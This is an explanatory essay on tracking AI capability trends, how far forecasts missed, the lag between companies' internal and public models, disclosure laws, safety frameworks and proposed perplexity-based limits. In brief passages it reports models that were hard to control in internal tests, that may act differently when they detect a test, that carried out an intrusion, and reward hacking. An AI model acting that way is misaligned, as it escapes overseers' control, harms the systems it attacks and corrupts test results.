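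The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI assumes that every model has a single level of ability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then looks for the values that best explain all the scores through

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

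### Whether progress sped up

METR's 50% horizon and Epoch AI's index have both risen faster since 2024. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

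The choice of tasks explains some of METR's change. On the old tasks, the doubling times for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the speed-up more carefully. The researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. They fitted each curve to earlier results, checked how well it predicted later ones, and repeated this as they added newer models. They focused mainly on the error over the following six months.

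They did this for four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

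Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted almost as well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that may be very different from those developers train for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to detect a change. The other three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, which a computer can grade, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

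The scale could also have produced some of the acceleration. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models and separate them more sharply than older tests did. The index is designed to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's steepness, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and real benchmarks follow it only roughly.

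METR's measure may have a similar problem. Its shortest tasks come from one collection and most of its longer ones from another, and the best models moved from the first collection to the second at about the time the trend steepened. The two measures may therefore agree because they share a flaw. WeirdML is a single test that doesn't combine collections in this way. Its results are consistent with a shared flaw in the other two measures, but also with Epoch AI's explanations.

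A scale can be useful for forecasting even if equal steps on it are not equal steps in ability, as long as past results on it predict later ones. Unequal steps would be a more serious problem for anyone who takes a steeper line as proof that AI research itself has sped up.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the index, the new model scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would take about six months. The title's larger figure comes from Anthropic's fitted line, which rises 4.28 times as fast after Opus 4.6 as before. At that rate, two months bring as much progress as about 8.6 months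 did earlier.

That multiple depends heavily on where the new line begins. If it begins one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the pace rises by a factor of only 1.86.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since the model cost about five times as much to use and was probably about five times as large. AI could have learned general planning skills that make ever longer tasks possible. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Anthropic credited human research but kept the details secret.

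The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was little help. Anthropic announced it only nine days later, and it was back on the old trend. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, they estimated that Mythos Preview was also roughly on trend.

Estimates of the time horizon implied by the jump varied widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the scores and horizons of earlier models. Todd estimated about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. METR could establish only that the horizon was probably above 16 hours, because its test is unreliable beyond that point.

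Todd also proposed checking whether Mythos Preview would reach about six hours at 80% success. In October Todd wrote that AI had passed three hours in April and was on track for six by the end of the year, so Mythos Preview presumably fell short. Even three hours would be a large gain, because Opus 4.6 had managed about one.

Ruling out a single jump with no change of pace took seven months, until November, and required private data from Anthropic. Zvi grants that the public models alone could show such a jump at Mythos Preview, but the internal models METR saw at Anthropic do not fit that account. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

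### Jumps on tests with a threshold

Scores on two other tests rose even more abruptly. One is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can also make a large difference to its score.

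The other test is the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, such a large change in the success rate within a few model releases looks like a discontinuity.

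Steady progress can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's ability rises by one level every two months. On a test with one task at each level from 1 to 10, its score rises by ten percentage points every two months. On a test whose ten tasks are all at level 6, it scores zero for ten months and 100% in the twelfth. METR's tasks, which take people from seconds to many hours, are more like the first test. The simulated network is more like the second, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds.

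This doesn't prove that the underlying progress was steady, since a new training method could also have caused a real jump. Testers can check whether it was steady by giving credit for each stage of an attack or by using easier versions of the test. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's smaller, weakly defended network, eight months before the institute reported the result on the hardest one.

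### When models outgrow a test

A test also stops giving warning once the best models can do nearly all of it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR's horizon estimates had become uncertain even before Mythos Preview. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The previous best Claude model had a horizon of about five hours, so the interval is consistent with anything from almost no progress in two and a half months to nearly four doublings. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a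 statistical artefact.

In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main result, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), is that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse than people on work that needs judgement.

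AI agents have more room to improve on tests based on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. These agents therefore fail about half the time on tasks of a few hours, although the best models have a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tests.

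Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results are probably better evidence than the horizon of when AI will replace researchers, but the OpenAI figures also rose quickly, so they are not evidence of a slow trend.

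### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took an online survey around the start of 2025. They expected unusually fast progress; half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Todd had contributed some of them through LEAP, a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The table combines results from both reviews:

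| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
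| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematical problem | Median AI researcher | About 2054 | September 2026 |

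Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever a company leader expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

The mathematical forecast was the furthest off. The more than 1,000 researchers who answered that survey in December 2024, all of whom had published at leading conferences, expected this milestone in about 30 years. It came in less than two, when OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

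Respondents to the 2025 survey were also less accurate about some of the abilities that matter most for safety. They underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting about 2% when the actual figure was 0.6%.

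Forecasters made similar errors before 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks.

Recent data didn't always make forecasts accurate either. One group of researchers used results up to April 2026 to forecast the 50% time horizon of AI working without written reasoning, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

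### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people did expect too much. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that this had not happened by September 2025. It had happened at Anthropic by September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported. That was 18 months after the forecast, at the outer limit of Todd's rule.

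*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Readers commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) in August noted that the scenario had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best score so far was about 75%. It also implied an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, and GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. One reader took this as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve.

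The delay was short, since AI passed three hours the following April. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

In the survey, people who expected machines to outdo workers at everything by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who thought it would take longer. This is a reason not to put much weight on short-term accuracy, since people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much further AI has to go.

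### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd blames the low forecasts on two errors, one of which was doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 would take it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but her median forecast was 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

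Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a few weeks later. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. She cited the estimate itself, though it was uncertain, and the fact that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She also suggested that very long projects can be split into shorter tasks, so an AI that can do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on projects of almost any size.

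The forecast depended heavily on which trend was extrapolated. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a horizon that doubles every 196 days reaches 18 hours after a year. With a doubling time of 131 days it reaches 35 hours, and with 89 days it reaches 86. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, although it had changed its tasks by then. The January median was too low, but the result was at the top of Cotra's original range. The revised forecast may prove too high.

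METR had little data on the faster of the two trends in early 2025. If both trends were equally likely, a forecast between them was a reasonable summary, even though it was likely to be wrong. But forecasts had also been too low in 2022, so forecasters had some reason to lean towards the faster trend.

Todd also misread low scores. When progress multiplies a score, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. A model at 4% may therefore be only a few doublings from solving most of the test.

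Forecasts for FrontierMath depend on how the trend is extended. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it is better to track the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which raised the odds 34-fold, from about 0.02 to 0.69. Another 34-fold rise would take the odds to 23 and the score to 96% by the end of 2026. Adding the same 39 percentage points again would take the score to only 79%.

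The starting point also matters, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24% just before 2025 began. The odds only slightly more than doubled in 2025, and another year at that pace would give a score of 60%. Both figures are well above Todd's 32%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors, and found that forecasts made after that were more accurate.

Neither correction would have been enough to predict the Navier–Stokes result. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. The FrontierMath trend could show when AI would solve nearly all the test's problems, but not whether it could then solve problems that no one had solved.

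### How much warning the trend gave

The trend gave a fair idea of when AI would do longer tasks. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned that the horizon might now be doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported this. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, so reaching 40 hours would take 5.3 doublings. At four months each, that would happen around the end of 2026, which was close to right. At the older pace of seven months, it would happen in the spring of 2028.

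A reader who immediately trusted the faster trend therefore had about 20 months of warning. A reader who waited for METR's larger set of tasks in early 2026 had less than a year, and one who waited for Epoch AI's test of the curves had seven months. The faster trend on Epoch AI's index had begun in April 2024, so confirming it took about two years.

Warnings of particular events were shorter and harder to interpret. Todd's figure of about 40% on FrontierMath came nine months before the Navier–Stokes solution, and the first success on a small test network came eight months before the report on the hardest network. Neither indicated when the later event would happen.

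People who follow AI closely were still revising their expectations in late 2026. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that its panel had already raised its forecasts of AI's impact by May. METR's study of Anthropic in November led to further revisions, although *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that people could have made many of them months earlier from what AI companies were already saying. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the field still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

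Even the best of these warnings was too short for slow preparations. A government that needed three years to get ready for AI that could do a week's work would have had to start in November 2023, before the faster trend began.

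## Whether a warning reaches those who must act in time

Governments and the public can usually test only the models that AI companies release, and by late 2026 the companies had much stronger unreleased models. Outsiders therefore learn of some warning signs late, and some outsiders then need years to respond.

### Who sees the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources for Axios. They say both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but in the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the gap between their internal and public models. The public had also seen some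 of what such models can do. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

The delay between internal use and release has varied a lot. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, recall that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. They thought competition had since shortened such delays. Buck guessed that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate is for a researcher who already hears a lot of industry gossip, so a legislator is probably further behind.

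Some later delays were longer. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, and the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

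A constant release delay hides a larger capability gap when progress speeds up. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, a model that stays internal for four months is about 2.2 times ahead of the public ones by this measure. If it doubles every two months, the same delay puts the internal model four times ahead. Buck and Anders also expect delays to grow if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals because its AI is speeding up its research, since that company would feel less pressure to release anything. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that the company would have strong reason to guard its advantage, so the most important systems could become invisible to policymakers.

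Holding a model back for safety has the same effect. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and respond to AI. Delay also keeps useful tools from people outside the companies, including safety researchers. A company that delays a dangerous model may therefore protect the public from that model but leave people less prepared for the next one.

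Outside testers can help only if companies give them access. One expert told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary, and that testing periods are short for the same reason. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

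Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Zvi's *AI #197* mentions that OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators. But giving evaluators access isn't enough to inform the public, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

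### What the disclosure laws require

Two American states require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new model of that size. The law protects employees who report dangers.

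Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

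These deadlines are short, but they start with an incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injuries. A sharp rise in a model's capabilities is not an incident in itself. A less prominent duty in SB 53 is more useful for warning. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. If a developer starts using a model internally just after sending one summary, officials may not read about it until the next. Buck's well-connected outsider would probably have heard of it by then.

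The public learns less than the officials. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Neither state requires companies to publish benchmark scores for unreleased models or the speed of their research, the figures METR needed to detect the acceleration at Anthropic.

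### Responses that companies promised in advance

AI companies have tried to put the if-then idea into practice with safety frameworks, which tie specific safeguards to specific abilities. For example, a company might promise to protect a model more strongly against theft once it can seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and notes that most of these efforts are voluntary.

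A safety framework needs a margin between its warning threshold and the dangerous level, because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests each time effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic wanted the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model is just below the warning threshold at one test and its effective computing power has grown fourfold by the next, so it would then need only 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level.

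How much time a warning gives depends on the pace of progress. In Davidson's model of takeoff, effective computing power grows at one of two rates. At the slower rate, fivefold a year, it takes three months to grow by a factor of 1.5. At the faster rate, 100-fold a year, it takes about a month. A company that needs two months to install its safeguards would be ready in time at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

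The frameworks also depended on companies keeping to them when rivals might not. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the competition they now cite as a reason for such changes. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

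AI companies faced competitive pressure to loosen their safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that pauses alone could likewise lose its lead without reducing the danger much. If every company reasons this way, promises to pause are least likely to be kept when several companies are close to the same threshold, which is when governments would most want to rely on them.

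Companies did hold back later in the year, but they decided when. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

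Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic's filing to go public also discloses a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The newsletter raises a similar objection to Anthropic's new rule to wait 14 days before using a frontier model to build more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

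SB 53 makes such promises somewhat firmer, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But a developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A government therefore can't count on a promise when it plans its response, though it can find out if a company withdraws it.

### A shared limit on ability

Limits that apply to all developers could remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that does exactly what people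 intend could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding.

They want to base the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Benchmarks soon become too easy, but developers have tracked perplexity for years, and Pachocki believes that most surprising new abilities come from improvements in it. The post also gives OpenAI's own figures for its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measured on the company's internal code:

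| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the last range before anyone uses such a model. They would also commit not to cross a first limit until they could monitor AI better, for example with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The companies would then have a warning sign they could all measure in advance and a response they had already agreed on.

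However, the figures don't show where to put the limit. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and does not know what will appear next. A limit at 0.70 might come well before a new danger appears or just after.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, answered by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

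IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points, which is about 17 months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview.

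Kaplan also expects developers to game a measure once limits depend on it. A limit on pretraining could lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He would combine checks, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He also favours a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

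Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, and had proposed using it alongside other measurements. The two therefore disagree mostly about how much to rely on it. Comparing companies is harder, because they train on different data and test on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

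### How long responses have taken

Some people have responded to an AI finding within days. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration the next day. They could act quickly because the decision was theirs and nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to replace.

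Repairing PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, was more complicated. Its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, but site owners then had to install them. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, though there was no sign of mass attacks. Owners who had not installed the fixes by then were at risk of attack.

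In April, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The group included Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Blaze. The length of their head start depends on how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests, which developers can't easily train for.

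If the lag is counted from the June release, defenders who gained access in April had between six and 12 months. Delaying the release may also have slowed Chinese developers, because it gave them less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Even so, the PHP flaws were still there six months after the defenders began.

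Laws have taken much longer than any of these responses:

| Response | Beginning | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK's designers withdraw it | Anthropic publishes the attack, 28 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 1 day |
| OpenAI decides how to release Astra | It slows the release, mid-August 2026 | It announces a plan, 1 September 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Mythos | It holds the model back, February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
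| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's AI safety law | First bill, SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 23 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | First proposal, April 2021 | Rules begin to apply, August 2025 | 52 months |

OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could make that decision alone, but a law needs a majority and a signature, and the first attempt can fail. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so the count for California begins with a different bill. The EU's first proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the legislative process.

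If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 54-fold in 23 months. A bill drafted when AI could do an hour's work would take effect when AI could do more than a week's. These laws also deal mainly with disclosure, so they help officials notice a danger but leave most of the preparation undone.

The count also leaves out the time before anyone drafts a bill. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026 that the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress. After the November report about unreleased models, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nine months passed between that near-indifference and one senator's call for urgent action, and other members may spend more time disputing the signs.

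Congress can take less than 22 months in an emergency, but an emergency law has to rely on agencies, experts and equipment that already exist. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. That would give officials time to carry out an existing plan, but hardly enough time to write one.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials who know that a response will take years still have to decide when to begin. They face the evidence dilemma, in which acting too early and waiting too long are both dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

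SB 53 may already be an example. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to pick out the most advanced models, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家. If he counts operations as the law does, Anthropic could have released most of its models that year without the report SB 53 requires for a new frontier model. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

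A limit on loss set in 2023 would have become just as outdated. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved greatly through other kinds of training. Someone who waited until 2026 could have chosen a better measure.

Early caution can also prove unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but sceptics still cite it when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

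Evidence about AI capabilities goes out of date quickly, which is part of the case for acting before there is proof. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, the best models could complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. Anyone who waits for a careful review is reading about older models, and the public models are already behind developers' internal ones.

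Delay also adds to a response time that is already long. Suppose a legislature needs 23 months to put a law into effect, and AI's time horizon doubles every four months. If the legislature waits eight months before starting, the time horizon will have grown about 215-fold by the time the law takes effect, instead of 54-fold.

Companies have sometimes acted without proof of danger. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can loosen a safeguard in days if later tests show it was unnecessary, so a mistaken one does little harm. The argument for waiting for proof is stronger for a licensing agency or an international treaty, which is harder to undo.

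Some measures also produce the evidence officials are waiting for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers for this purpose. Reporting takes some effort and requires companies to give up some secrecy, but it would be useful whether AI speeds up or slows down. Officials would still need to make slower preparations, because otherwise they may learn of a danger sooner but have nothing ready to use against it.

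Cryptography shows how starting early can help people act on a later warning. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption and signatures that could withstand quantum computers, although nobody knew when a dangerous one would exist. It published the first standards in 2024, and its draft plan that year gave users until 2035 to finish switching. In early December 2026, after advances in breaking codes, US agencies and eight technology companies urged everyone to switch quickly, as Zvi reports. They could do so because the standards had been ready for two years. Starting early also left time to test further candidates and find the weakness in one of them, HAWK, before anyone relied on it.
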